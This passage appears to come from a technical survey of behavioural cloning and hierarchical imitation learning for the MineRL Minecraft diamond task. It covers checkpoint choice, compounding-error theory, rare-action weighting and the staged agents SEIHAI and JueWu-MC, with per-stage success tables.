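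SneakySquids started with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained only on text from the web, to predict the next word. The team trained it further to predict human actions from a sequence of observations. A convolutional network, a standard type for images, turned each frame into a list of numbers that GPT-2 received in place of a word, and the encoded inventory supplied a second list. The agent moved smoothly and managed short bursts of crafting. The pretrained model learned faster and scored higher than a similar one that started from random weights, so some of what it had learned from text carried over to predicting sequences of actions.

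Even so, the agent finished well behind WinOrGoHome's. According to the organisers' report, the small amount of training data severely limited its performance. Pretraining on text evidently did not make up for the shortage of data.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from some point in training. In supervised learning, people usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on data held back from training. That rule fails here, because Amiranashvili and colleagues found that the loss on unseen human games rose during training while the agent's play improved. A rising loss is usually a sign that the network is memorising its training data, but they suggest that human players differ too much for anyone to predict one person's actions reliably from another's. Their three training runs also had nearly identical losses but produced checkpoints that played very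 differently.

The problem also occurs in robotics. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports that validation loss was lowest early in training, that performance peaked much later, and that holding back more data for validation did not help. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move a chess king. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but the arm failed every trial at that point. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, yet the arm succeeded in 10 per cent of trials.

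This is partly because the loss is an average over recorded moments. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, point out that some deviations from the human are harmless because the agent can correct them, while a single one may ruin the episode. Many small errors can therefore produce a higher loss than one disastrous error. The loss also includes predictions for late moments in a recording that the agent would never reach because of earlier mistakes.

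Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, studied why neighbouring checkpoints play so differently. They trained networks to copy an expert controlling simulated walking robots, and made the task easy by using plentiful data and a network that could represent the expert exactly. The reward still swung sharply from one update to the next, while the loss barely changed. Each update depends on a small random batch, which introduces tiny random changes in the weights. Over 1,000 steps of walking, the effects of these changes built up enough to decide whether the robot walked or fell. A full diamond episode has 18,000 steps.

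Their most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights,

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where $\theta_{t+1}$ holds the weights after the latest update and $\gamma$ is a small number. The agent then plays with the averaged weights $\tilde\theta$. This reduced the swings in every setting they tried and never hurt performance, at almost no extra cost. Kripner and Straka found a similar benefit from a final stretch of training in which the learning rate falls to zero. One checkpoint succeeded in 29 per cent of trials as it stood and in 60 per cent after this stretch, compared with 49 per cent after equally long training at the full rate. Averaging the weights gave 57 per cent. UEFDRL's experience is a reason for caution, since reducing the learning rate did not make its Minecraft agent steady. Averaging is still worth trying first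 because it costs so little, but neither UEFDRL nor mc_rl reports having tested it.

Even with averaging, agents still have to be tested in the game. The code that Amiranashvili and colleagues released saves a snapshot every 100,000 training steps and tests each one separately. The best score in such a comparison is too high, because the top snapshot usually owes part of its score to luck. If eight snapshots are equally good and their scores vary as much as HelloWorld's did, with a standard deviation of 52, the best average over 100 episodes will exceed the true score by about 7 points. Testing the chosen snapshot again in new worlds and reporting only the second result avoids this error. To judge the training method rather than one agent, it is better to average over several late snapshots and several runs, as Kanervisto and colleagues did for most of their video games.

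Testing eight snapshots for 100 full-length episodes each would take 14.4 million steps, nearly twice the competition's budget of 8 million. A program that had to choose its own snapshot during the organisers' training run could run about 55 full-length episodes for each of the eight, or none in the imitation-only track of 2020.

A better score computed from the recordings could then at least narrow the choice of checkpoint. Kim and colleagues give a checkpoint full marks at each step where its action differs from the human's by no more than human actions differ from each other in similar situations. They multiply the marks along the recording, so an early mistake reduces the credit for everything after it. On simulated robot tasks, the resulting ranking correlated with actual success at 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the validation loss. But the method relies on distances between arm movements,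 so a Minecraft version would need a way to measure how far "craft sticks" is from "place table".

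## Finding the item where the agent stops, and the cause

Testing a checkpoint in the game also shows where in the item chain each episode ended. The developer then has to find out why the agent stopped there, since an agent that never places its crafting table needs a different remedy from one that has run out of wood at that stage.

### Measuring each link of the chain

An agent obtains a late item only if it gets past all the earlier ones. Its chance of doing so is the product of the conditional success rates:

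$$p_K = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_K,$$

where $p_K$ is the share of episodes in which the agent obtains item $K$, and $c_k$ is the share that obtain item $k$ among those that obtained the item before it. Eleven links separate the first log from the diamond. An agent that gets past each of them 90 per cent of the time will turn a first log into a diamond in $0.9^{11}$, or 31 per cent, of episodes. To do so half the time, it needs about 94 per cent at every link.

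Because the rates multiply, the weakest step deserves most of the work. If ten steps each have a 95 per cent success rate and one has 20 per cent, the agent completes all eleven in 12 per cent of episodes. Perfecting the ten good steps raises that to 20 per cent, but bringing the weak one up to 50 per cent raises it to 30. UEFDRL's agent had a weak step like this at the wooden pickaxe, where its success rate fell from a half in the first round to a fifth in the final. At the earlier rate, the agent would have obtained every later item two and a half times as often, provided its success rates on the later steps stayed the same. Those rates might have fallen, since an agent that gets past a hard step late has less of its 15 minutes left.

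Amiranashvili and colleagues note that failing a single step keeps the agent from going further, so if an agent never makes a wooden pickaxe, we can't tell how well it would mine iron. When Kanervisto and colleagues supplied the crafting steps by hand, one of UEFDRL's agents got as far as an iron ingot in 3 of 200 games.

Some neighbouring items can be obtained in either order, so it is safer to measure the success rate for each item only over episodes in which the agent held the ingredients. Few episodes reach the later items, which makes their rates less precise. If only 20 of 100 episodes produce a crafting table, a measured rate of 20 per cent for the wooden pickaxe has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Distinguishing a rate of 20 per cent from one of 50 per cent with confidence takes about 40 episodes with a crafting table for each agent.

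To find the cause, the builder should also log what the agent held and saw at each step, and the probability the network gave to the action the agent needed. Three causes look different in this log.

| Cause | What the log shows | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare decisive action | The agent holds the ingredients in an ordinary place for a long time, and the network gives the needed command a low probability | Issue the command for the agent and see whether it carries on |
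| Compounding error | The agent is somewhere no human player went, such as the bottom of its own pit, and often repeats itself | Start the agent from a human player's situation at the same stage |
| Search or missing materials | The agent behaves sensibly but lacks an ingredient when time runs out | Give it the ingredient, or start it beside the source |

UEFDRL's hand-written crafting was a test of the first kind. The other two tests follow from the definitions, but no team's report describes running them.

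### Rare decisive actions

Kanervisto and colleagues counted how often players used each control in the recordings of the diamond task.

| Control | Share of frames (%) |
|---|---|
| Attack | 50.84 |
| Forward | 18.91 |
| Turn the camera sideways or up and down | 13.5 to 15.2 for each |
| Jump | 3.46 |
| Place a block | 0.48 |
| Equip a tool | 0.08 |
| Craft by hand | 0.07 |
| Craft beside a table | 0.04 |
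| Smelt beside a furnace | 0.01 |

Crafting beside a table, which includes making all the pickaxes and the furnace, takes up one frame in 2,500. The command for a wooden pickaxe takes up about 0.01 per cent of frames, or one frame in every eight minutes of play.

The cloning loss falls very little when the network learns such an action. A network that gives the wooden pickaxe a probability of 0.0001 in every situation has an average loss of about 0.001 from it. Learning exactly when to craft the pickaxe can reduce the loss by no more than that. UEFDRL's total loss late in training was about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.028 from batch to batch, so the possible reduction was far smaller than the noise. Someone training the agent would not notice from the loss curve whether it had learned to make a pickaxe.

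In play, the difference is enormous. If the network gives an action the probability $q$ at each step, the agent takes it at least once in $n$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Probability per step | Within 1 second (20 steps) | Within 10 seconds (200 steps) | Within 100 seconds (2,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
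| 0.1 | 88% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An agent that spends ten seconds beside its crafting table will usually make a pickaxe if $q = 0.01$, but almost certainly won't if $q = 0.0001$. If the agent holds each action for four steps, it makes only 50 decisions in that time, and its chance of making a pickaxe at $q = 0.01$ falls to 39 per cent.

But rarity alone does not explain which actions a network fails to learn. Kanervisto and colleagues had the three agents from their shorter training runs play 20 games and looked at how probable each action was when the agent had the materials for it. The probability of crafting a wooden pickaxe was consistently above 50 per cent, which surprised the team. The agents had more trouble with the crafting table. For both making and placing it, 99 per cent of the probabilities were below 60 per cent, and none was above 80 per cent. The team saw agents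 reliably gather wood and make a table but seldom place it, even when they needed it for the next item.

These figures leave part of the failure unexplained. An agent that gave "place table" a probability of only 5 per cent at each decision would try it at least once within ten seconds 92 per cent of the time. Either the typical probability, which the paper does not report, was far below the published maximum, or many attempts failed, as they do when the agent isn't looking at a free spot within reach.

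A likely reason for the contrast is that the network learns how often players take an action in similar situations, rather than overall. A player standing at a table with planks and sticks but no pickaxe nearly always makes one at once. A player carrying a table may walk on for a minute before placing it, so most recorded frames with a table in the inventory show the player doing something else. A network that copies those frames will also keep carrying the table. Neither UEFDRL nor any other team tested this explanation.

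The organisers also blamed rarity. In their report on the 2021 competition, Kanervisto and colleagues point out that making the wooden pickaxe takes several steps in the right order, which the agent needs to complete only once in an episode. They were explaining why reinforcement learners struggle even though the reward for the pickaxe arrives immediately. As evidence, they cite the fact that the research-track agents dropped off at that item and the intro-track winner did not. That comparison alone is weak support for rarity, because the intro-track winner also had a readable inventory and had trained on 2.5 billion frames of play. They also name the limit of eight million training steps as an obstacle, but it matters much less to a cloned agent.

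### Compounding error

The standard theoretical explanation for the failures of cloning is older than MineRL. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

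$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case, the agent never recovers and loses all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Multiplying the two and summing over all $t$ gives an expected loss of at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and no more than $T$.

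The bound is uninformative for a diamond episode of $T = 18{,}000$ steps with one error in 10,000 steps, because $T^2\varepsilon$ is 32,400, more than the number of steps in the episode. It becomes informative only when the error rate falls below one in 18,000. Adding up the terms exactly gives a worst case of about 9,650 lost steps, a little over half the episode. Holding each action for four steps cuts $T$ to 4,500 decisions, and at the same error rate per decision the bound drops to 2,025, or 45 per cent of those decisions. This may be partly why repeating actions helped, though no team tested it.

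Real agents disagree with humans far more often than once in 10,000 steps. UEFDRL's loss of 1.5 means the network typically gave the player's exact combination of controls a probability of about one in five. Since such agents still sometimes made stone tools, most disagreements must be harmless, like turning a moment later than the player did. A disagreement does harm when the agent can't undo it and it leads to a situation that isn't in the recordings. UEFDRL's agent putting away its pickaxe is a small example.

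#### Asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. train a policy on the expert's recordings;
2. let the policy play, and record the situations it gets into;
3. ask the expert what to do in each of those situations;
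4. add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

The agent thereby learns to recover from its own mistakes. The guaranteed limit on the extra steps it loses compared with the expert improves to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the agent's own situations and $u$ is the most steps that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. If an expert could repair any mistake within a second, $u$ would be 20 steps, and at one error in 10,000 actions the limit would be 36 of the episode's 18,000 steps. If a mistake ruins the rest of the episode, as when the agent falls into lava, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

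MineRL teams could not use DAgger. Kanervisto and colleagues considered it for UEFDRL, but they had no expert to ask and the rules banned additional data. The organisers' retraining would have been another obstacle, because a program running alone on their computers can't consult a human player. DAgger is most practical when the expert is a program. For example, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language models that write software, with a teacher model labelling the situations that the student reaches.

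*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) shows how much the source of the labels can matter when a robotic student policy learns from a teacher. The student retrieved objects successfully in 66.7 per cent of test scenes after training on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, and in 87.8 per cent after training on the same number of labels from situations the student had reached. Even 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs gave only 78.8 per cent. The teacher's runs averaged about 13 labels each, so the gap appeared in a task far shorter than the search for a diamond.

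#### Does cloning have to get worse with length?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the idea that long tasks are inherently bad for cloning. They studied the logarithmic loss that the MineRL teams used. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cloned policy's shortfall in reward is at most

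$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of recordings and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the network could represent. The length of the task does not appear.

The proof compares whole games instead of single steps. Minimising the logarithmic loss finds the policy that makes the recorded games, taken whole, most probable. With enough recordings, the chance that agent and expert differ anywhere in a game becomes small. That chance is the same whether one follows the expert's game or the agent's, because the two are identical until the first difference. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how badly the agent does after leaving the expert's path. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. Longer recordings contain more examples, which under the conditions of the proof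 lower the error rate enough to offset the extra steps.

Foster and colleagues checked the result on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game at different task lengths. The cloned policy's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task grew longer. Their experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning, which fit the theory better than human players do.

The result depends on several conditions, and the diamond task meets only some of them:

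- **The total reward has a fixed ceiling.** It does, at 1,571.
- **The policy uses the same weights at every step.** A single policy does.
- **The network can represent the expert's policy.** This is doubtful, because the players had senses and a memory that UEFDRL's network lacked.
- **The expert is consistent.** The recordings come from many people who play differently. For an inconsistent expert the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it can take four times as many recordings.

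Neither the new bound nor the old one is useful for predicting a score. If a network had a million weights and each could take only two values, $\log|\Pi|$ would be about 693,000, but there are only 211 recordings of the diamond task. The analysis is useful because it shifts attention from length to what the network can represent.

Later work has mostly examined what happens when the conditions fail. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that length matters again when the network cannot represent the expert. Even if some available policy comes close to the expert, cloning may choose one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the number of steps. They proved that no method that sums a loss over single steps can avoid this in general, even if it queries the expert during training. One of their examples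 is an expert who uses the full history and a network that sees only the present, which describes UEFDRL's agent well.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) tried to get around the problem with a method that queries the expert along the agent's own path, as DAgger does, but only requires the network to be able to represent how much reward the expert would go on to collect after each action. That can be much simpler than representing everything the expert does. In their tests, the method beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. They also proved that recordings alone cannot provide the same benefit, so a MineRL team could not have obtained it.

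Mistakes in the recordings could be just as harmful. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the expert takes a stray action with probability $\eta$ at each step and that the agent should do as well as the expert would without those slips. The number of recordings needed then grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 18,000 steps, a slip rate of one in 10,000 multiplies the recordings needed by 6, and a rate of one in 1,000 multiplies them by 66 million. Learning by querying the expert avoids this exponential growth. The result matters less for Minecraft because about half of the recorded games ended with a diamond despite the players' slips. An agent that only matched those players would have beaten every entry in the competition.

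The camera raises a separate difficulty because it turns by a continuous amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in imitating continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down after a disturbance. The MineRL teams replaced the continuous camera with a short list of turns. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that such rounding keeps the growth polynomial if small disturbances fade and the policy changes smoothly between situations. Minecraft guarantees neither condition, since a slightly wrong turn at the edge of a ravine can end the episode. Cao and Xie also found that fixed bins are safer than categories learned from data, which can have a small average error and still lead to large losses. The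 k-means clusters used in 2020 and 2021 were learned from data.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) shows that if cost is counted per labelled situation instead of per full recording, a version of DAgger, which queries the expert, provably needs fewer labels than cloning, as long as mistakes are easy to repair. This advantage disappears once a queried label costs about $R/\mu$ times as much as a recorded one, where $R$ is the maximum total reward and $\mu$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. In the diamond task, a fatal step just before the diamond loses 1,024 of the 1,571 points, so $R/\mu$ is at most about 1.5. The guarantee would therefore have offered little even if the rules had allowed such queries.

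Given these results, the network and its inputs are the first things to improve for a builder who has only recordings, since the length of the task is fixed. Amiranashvili and colleagues got a large gain from a bigger image network, which fits this advice.

### Search and missing materials

Some episodes stall even though the agent has learned every action it needs. For example, Amiranashvili and colleagues' best agent often got stuck without trees or buried without materials.

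Their tree-chopping test helps to distinguish trouble chopping trees from trouble finding them. The agent always starts that task in a forest, and the cloned agent came close to the maximum of 64 logs after only 50,000 training steps, so chopping is easy to copy when trees are in view. In the diamond task, the agent may have to find a forest first. But bad starts can't explain every failure to get a first log, because HelloWorld's agent ended more than a third of its episodes without one, while X3's agent rarely failed to find one in the team's own tests.

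An agent can easily run out of wood underground because only the first log earns a reward, and the shortage shows up minutes later, far from any tree. An agent that leaves the forest with three logs has 12 planks. It uses nine of them to make a crafting table, four sticks and the wooden pickaxe, which takes two of the sticks. The stone pickaxe takes the other two. The iron pickaxe needs two more sticks, so the agent must turn two of its three remaining planks into another batch, and the last plank is too little fuel to smelt three pieces of iron. Coal would solve the fuel problem, but an agent that left its crafting table on the surface also needs four more planks for a second one. Without coal, that agent needs 17 planks in total, or five logs.

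Being buried can also result from compounding error. Human players who dig down usually carry what they need, so the recordings contain few examples of someone underground with a stone pickaxe and no wood. An agent in that position is both short of materials and in an unfamiliar situation. Giving it a stack of planks would show which matters more, because if it then builds a table and carries on, the problem was the lack of wood.

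Iron is harder to find than wood because most of it is inside solid stone. An iron pickaxe also takes three ingots, but the agent earns no reward for ore or ingots after the first of each. Amiranashvili and colleagues' agent usually made a stone pickaxe but almost never an iron one. To get from one to the other, it had to find ore, make a furnace, smelt the ore and craft the pickaxe. The published figures do not show which of those steps failed most often.

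X3's entry in the 2021 intro track gives a rough idea of how many failures are due to the worlds themselves. Its behaviour was hand-written except for chopping trees, and it included a routine for clearing nearby veins of ore. According to the organisers' report, it made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs. At least that share of worlds therefore has enough iron within reach in 15 minutes, so the worlds do not explain why a cloned agent almost never makes the pickaxe. X3's agent found a diamond in 10 per cent of runs, or one in seven of those with an iron pickaxe, so search was still a serious obstacle even when the agent did not have to learn crafting.

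### Cheap fixes for rare actions

The obvious response to rare actions is to give them more weight in the loss:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i),$$

with a larger $w_i$ for rarer actions. UEFDRL tried this during the competition. The team also tried undersampling, which means discarding some of the frames that contain only common actions. Neither improved the agent.

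Kanervisto and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the mathematics suggests one reason. Suppose players take an action with probability $q$ in some situation, and the loss gives that action $w$ times the weight of the alternatives. The network then does best by predicting

$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

A weight of 5,000 would put an action that fills 0.01 per cent of frames on a par with one that fills half of them, but it would also turn a true probability of 0.0001 into 0.33. The agent would then attempt the action a third of the time in situations where a player almost never would. This does little harm for crafting, since a command without ingredients has no effect, but a great deal for placing blocks or changing tools. Heavy weights also make training depend on a few hundred examples, which the network can memorise.

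Label smoothing, a milder measure, did help UEFDRL. It trains the network towards a target that gives a little probability to actions the player did not take. The team set aside 0.5 per cent for each control, mainly to stop the network from ignoring rare actions. Each of the eight options for crafting beside a table therefore gets about 0.06 per cent, which gives the agent a 3 per cent chance of trying a given option in ten seconds. The gain must have come from more than these rare attempts, and the team says the smoothing was also meant to reduce overfitting.

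In the 2021 research track, WinOrGoHome avoided some of these problems by weighting frames by changes in the encoded inventory and held item, one of the team's four changes. Crafting a pickaxe, placing a table and equipping a tool all change that information, so the frames in which they succeed count for more. A command that has no effect gets no extra weight, however rare it is. The method doesn't require knowing what the encoded numbers mean, but a large change in the encoding need not correspond to an important change in the game.

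Feeding the current reward into the network may have mattered more, because an action that is rare over a whole game can be common within its stage. Suppose players usually spend ten seconds, or 200 frames, between making a crafting table and placing it. They then place the table in 1 of every 200 frames in that stage, compared with perhaps 1 in 10,000 over the whole game. A network that recognises the stage can match the higher rate, which raises the agent's chance of placing the table within ten seconds from 2 per cent to 63 per cent without distorting how it imitates the players elsewhere.

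The other two changes were to predict future rewards on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the 256 points for an iron pickaxe from vastly outweighing the single point for a log, and to lower the learning rate from 0.0000625 to 0.00001 during training. The final score of 22.97 was 80 per cent above NoActionWasted's, but some of that difference may be luck, because WinOrGoHome's score more than doubled between the two rounds. To find out which of the four changes matter, a builder can train one agent with all of them and four more that each leave out a different one, then compare how often each agent turns a crafting table into a wooden pickaxe.

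## Splitting the task into stages with a policy for each

WinOrGoHome fed the current reward into its network so that a single policy could behave differently at different stages. Other teams trained a separate sub-policy for each stage and a scheduler to switch between them. The winners of all three years did this: CDS with its agent ForgER in 2019, HelloWorld with SEIHAI in 2020 and X3 with JueWu-MC in 2021. Several teams that finished well below the best single cloned policies also did this, so the split alone can't explain the winners' scores.

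### Cutting the recordings

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general procedure, which they call hierarchical behavioural cloning. For the diamond task it works like this:

1. cut each recording into parts, one for each stage;
2. train a sub-policy for each stage on the matching parts only;
3. train a scheduler on the same parts to recognise the stage from what the player carries;
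4. during play, run the scheduler on the agent's own inventory and let the sub-policy it picks choose the action.

In Le and colleagues' version, the expert marks where each subtask begins. The MineRL players didn't do this, so the teams had to work out the stages from rewards or changes in the inventory.

Splitting the task at each reward is simplest, but it fails at the first log if the next sub-policy can only craft. The wooden pickaxe takes three logs and only the first earns a reward, so the rewards don't indicate when to switch to crafting. An agent that switches after one log stalls at a total reward of 7, or at 11 if it switches after two.

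Mao and colleagues instead split SEIHAI's recordings by item counts. The chopping stage ends when the player has just enough logs to reach the stone pickaxe, and the digging stage ends when the player has enough cobblestone for both the stone pickaxe and the furnace. Under the game's recipes, that means at least three logs, or four if the agent leaves its first crafting table behind, and 11 pieces of cobblestone. The team took its numbers from the recordings, which the organisers allowed. Obfuscation hid the inventory, but in some recordings every log and piece of cobblestone earned a reward, so the team could count both by adding up rewards.

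A team can also split the recordings at the first log and let the next sub-policy keep chopping, as people do in the recordings between the first log and the first planks. But this sub-policy then has to learn a single crafting command from a segment that is mostly chopping, which is again the problem of rare actions.

Lin and colleagues split JueWu-MC's recordings into stages according to how long each reward takes to earn. A reward that takes many actions gets its own stage, and consecutive rewards that players earn quickly share one. Planks, sticks, the crafting table and the wooden pickaxe form a single stage, for example, and the twelve rewards become seven stages. The goal of each stage is the situation players are typically in when it ends, which presumably lets the first stage continue past the first log.

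### Training the scheduler

Because the rules banned hand-written switching, the scheduler had to learn as well. This is an ordinary classification problem. JueWu-MC's scheduler is a small network that receives only the inventory $v$ and gives each stage $i$ a probability $\pi_\rho(i \mid v)$, where $\rho$ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises

$$L(\rho) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{v \in D_i}\left[\log \pi_\rho(i \mid v)\right],$$

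where $D_i$ is the set of recorded inventories from stage $i$ and $n$ is the number of stages. The formula averages within each stage before adding the stages together, so a few seconds of crafting count as much as several minutes of chopping. During play, the scheduler picks the most probable stage. In principle it could learn by reinforcement learning, but Lin and colleagues chose imitation because of the limits on training.

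CraftRL, the team that came fourth in 2019, balanced its data in a similar way, as its *MineRL Competition 2019* explains. The team searched the recordings for the moments when a player made a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe or a furnace. It assumed that the player chopped trees before the first of these moments and dug after it, and took only a few evenly spaced steps from each part. The team then trained the scheduler further with reinforcement learning.

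A scheduler needs to use the whole inventory, not just the number of logs. If it used only the log count, it would send the agent back to chopping as soon as the agent turned its logs into planks.

The crudest way to switch between policies is after a fixed time. In a starter program for the 2021 intro track, published on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021* page, a cloned sub-policy chops trees for 2,000 steps (100 seconds), and then a hand-written script takes over, no matter how many logs the agent has.

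### What theory says about splitting

Le and colleagues proved that splitting a task into subtasks can greatly reduce an expert's work, under conditions that the MineRL teams could not meet. They compared ordinary DAgger, in which the expert labels the agent's whole game, with a staged version. In that version, the expert first checks which subtasks the agent chose and whether it completed them, then labels individual actions only in subtasks that the agent chose correctly but failed to complete.

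Suppose a game has at most $k$ subtasks of at most $m$ actions each, labelling costs one unit per decision and checking a subtask costs one unit. Leaving aside the cost of checking whether each whole game succeeded, the bound on the expert's work in the staged version, divided by the bound for ordinary DAgger, is at most

$$\frac{2k + m}{km}.$$

With seven stages and 18,000 steps, this is about 14 per cent. The saving is largest when the number of subtasks is close to the number of steps in each. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that the expert answers questions during training, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns only from recordings.

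Le and colleagues tested hierarchical cloning in a simulated maze of 16 rooms, where the agent had to reach a target without stepping in lava. Hierarchical cloning succeeded more often than cloning with a single policy. The staged version of DAgger did best and approached a 100 per cent success rate in fewer than 1,000 games.

Splitting the task suits the maze better than it suits Minecraft. A route through the maze takes about ten subtasks of around five steps each, and there are only five kinds: go north, south, east or west, or go to the target. One recording can therefore contain several examples of the same subtask, all of which help train the same sub-policy. A diamond recording contains most stages only once, so splitting it gives each sub-policy a narrower task but no additional examples.

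Splitting the task also doesn't shorten the item chain. The agent still has to get through every stage, and each sub-policy starts wherever the previous one left the agent. If the chopping sub-policy leaves it at the bottom of a ravine, the crafting sub-policy starts in a situation that may not appear in the recordings it was trained on.

### SEIHAI's five stages

HelloWorld tried several methods for each stage and kept the best, according to Guss and colleagues. The table shows the team's choices and in how many of its 200 final episodes SEIHAI obtained each stage's main item.

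| Stage | Method | Episodes | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First log | Imitation with practice in the game | 128 | 64% |
| Wooden pickaxe | Behavioural cloning from the inventory | 92 | 72% |
| Cobblestone | Imitation without practice | 72 | 78% |
| Stone pickaxe | Random choice from a short list of actions | 63 | 88% |
| Iron ore | Digging mixed with random actions | 14 | 22% |

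**Chopping trees.** Mao and colleagues used soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for staying close to what the recordings show. The agent practised first in the tree-chopping task and then in the diamond task. For the diamond task, they used only the part of each recording before the first planks, because scenes of digging and crafting interfered with the sub-policy's training. They describe this cut as crucial. A deeper image network brought little improvement and took much longer to train.

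The sub-policy chose among 60 actions. Ordinary clustering tends to lose rare actions, so the team separated the recorded actions that changed the inventory from those that did not, then grouped each set into 30 clusters. The stage still had the most failures, with the agent getting no log in 72 episodes. Mao and colleagues blame starting places such as deserts, cliffs and open water, where the agent had to search for a tree.

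To train the sub-policy for crafting the wooden pickaxe, the team kept only the recorded moments at which an action changed the inventory. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons learned to predict the action from the inventory alone. Because the sub-policy receives no image and its action list leaves out ordinary movement, it apparently can't look for a better spot when there is no room for the crafting table.

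Thirty-six episodes produced a log but no wooden pickaxe. Eleven of them ended without planks. A single log is enough to make planks, so the scheduler probably never switched to crafting. Another 16, counting the one missing from the published list, ended with planks but neither sticks nor a table. Lack of wood can't explain those either, because one log yields enough planks for sticks or a table. The remaining nine ended with sticks, a table or both, and some of these may have lacked a third log.

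SEIHAI trained its stone-digging sub-policy only on recordings of human play, using a margin loss. The team skipped practice in the game, partly to save game steps and partly because every practice game has to start from the first stage. At SEIHAI's final success rates, more than half of those games would have ended before the agent had a wooden pickaxe.

*Align-RUDDER* (2020), which describes a staged Minecraft agent from outside the competitions, avoids this problem. When a game restarts, the agent's program can replay an earlier sequence of actions to reach the stage the agent needs to practise. The team trained each sub-policy first by cloning, then by reinforcement learning for 50,000 to 500,000 steps, and kept its best version. Under MineRL's rules, the replayed steps would presumably have counted towards the 8-million-step limit.

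The team trained no policy for the stage of crafting the stone pickaxe and furnace. Instead, it collected the recorded actions that changed the inventory at this stage, grouped them into clusters and had the agent pick one at random at each step. The agent can make the two items in either order, so it only has to try each command often enough. This stage had the highest conditional success rate of the five.

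**Searching for iron.** The last sub-policy took each action either from the digging sub-policy or at random, and the share of random actions grew over time. After finding iron ore, the agent acted entirely at random to try to get the remaining items by luck, but it never obtained an ingot.

The rates in the table come from the episode counts and differ slightly from those Mao and colleagues print, which are 64.0, 78.6, 78.3, 84.7 and 23.0 per cent. Multiplied together, their figures imply that 7.7 per cent of episodes reached iron ore, but the paper reports 7.0. The discrepancy appears to come from the second figure, 92 out of 117, which leaves out the 11 episodes that ended with a log and no planks, although Mao and colleagues count them as successes in the first. The fourth and fifth figures differ from the table only because they are based on the 61 episodes that produced a furnace, not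 on those that produced a stone pickaxe.

HelloWorld's first-round agent had only the first three sub-policies and scored 19.84. The final agent had all five and scored 39.55. The last two stages earned 24.3 of those points, enough to account for the whole improvement, even though one picked its actions at random and the other did so part of the time.

### JueWu-MC's seven stages

JueWu-MC had a scheduler like SEIHAI's, but it split the task into two more stages and used better methods for several of its stages. It also had only 10 actions for digging stone, compared with SEIHAI's 60.

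| Stage | Method | Number of actions | JueWu-MC's conditional rate | SEIHAI's conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logs | SQIL with improved image processing | 64 | 92% | 64% |
| 2. Wooden pickaxe | Vote among ten cloned policies | 5 | 96% | 72% |
| 3. Cobblestone | Imitation without practice | 10 | 96% | 78% |
| 4. Furnace | Random choice | 3 | 87% | 85% |
| 5. Iron ore | Reinforcement learning | Not reported | 46% | 23% |
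| 6. Iron pickaxe | Random choice | 3 | 11% | 0% |
| 7. Diamond | Reinforcement learning | Not reported | 0% | 0% |

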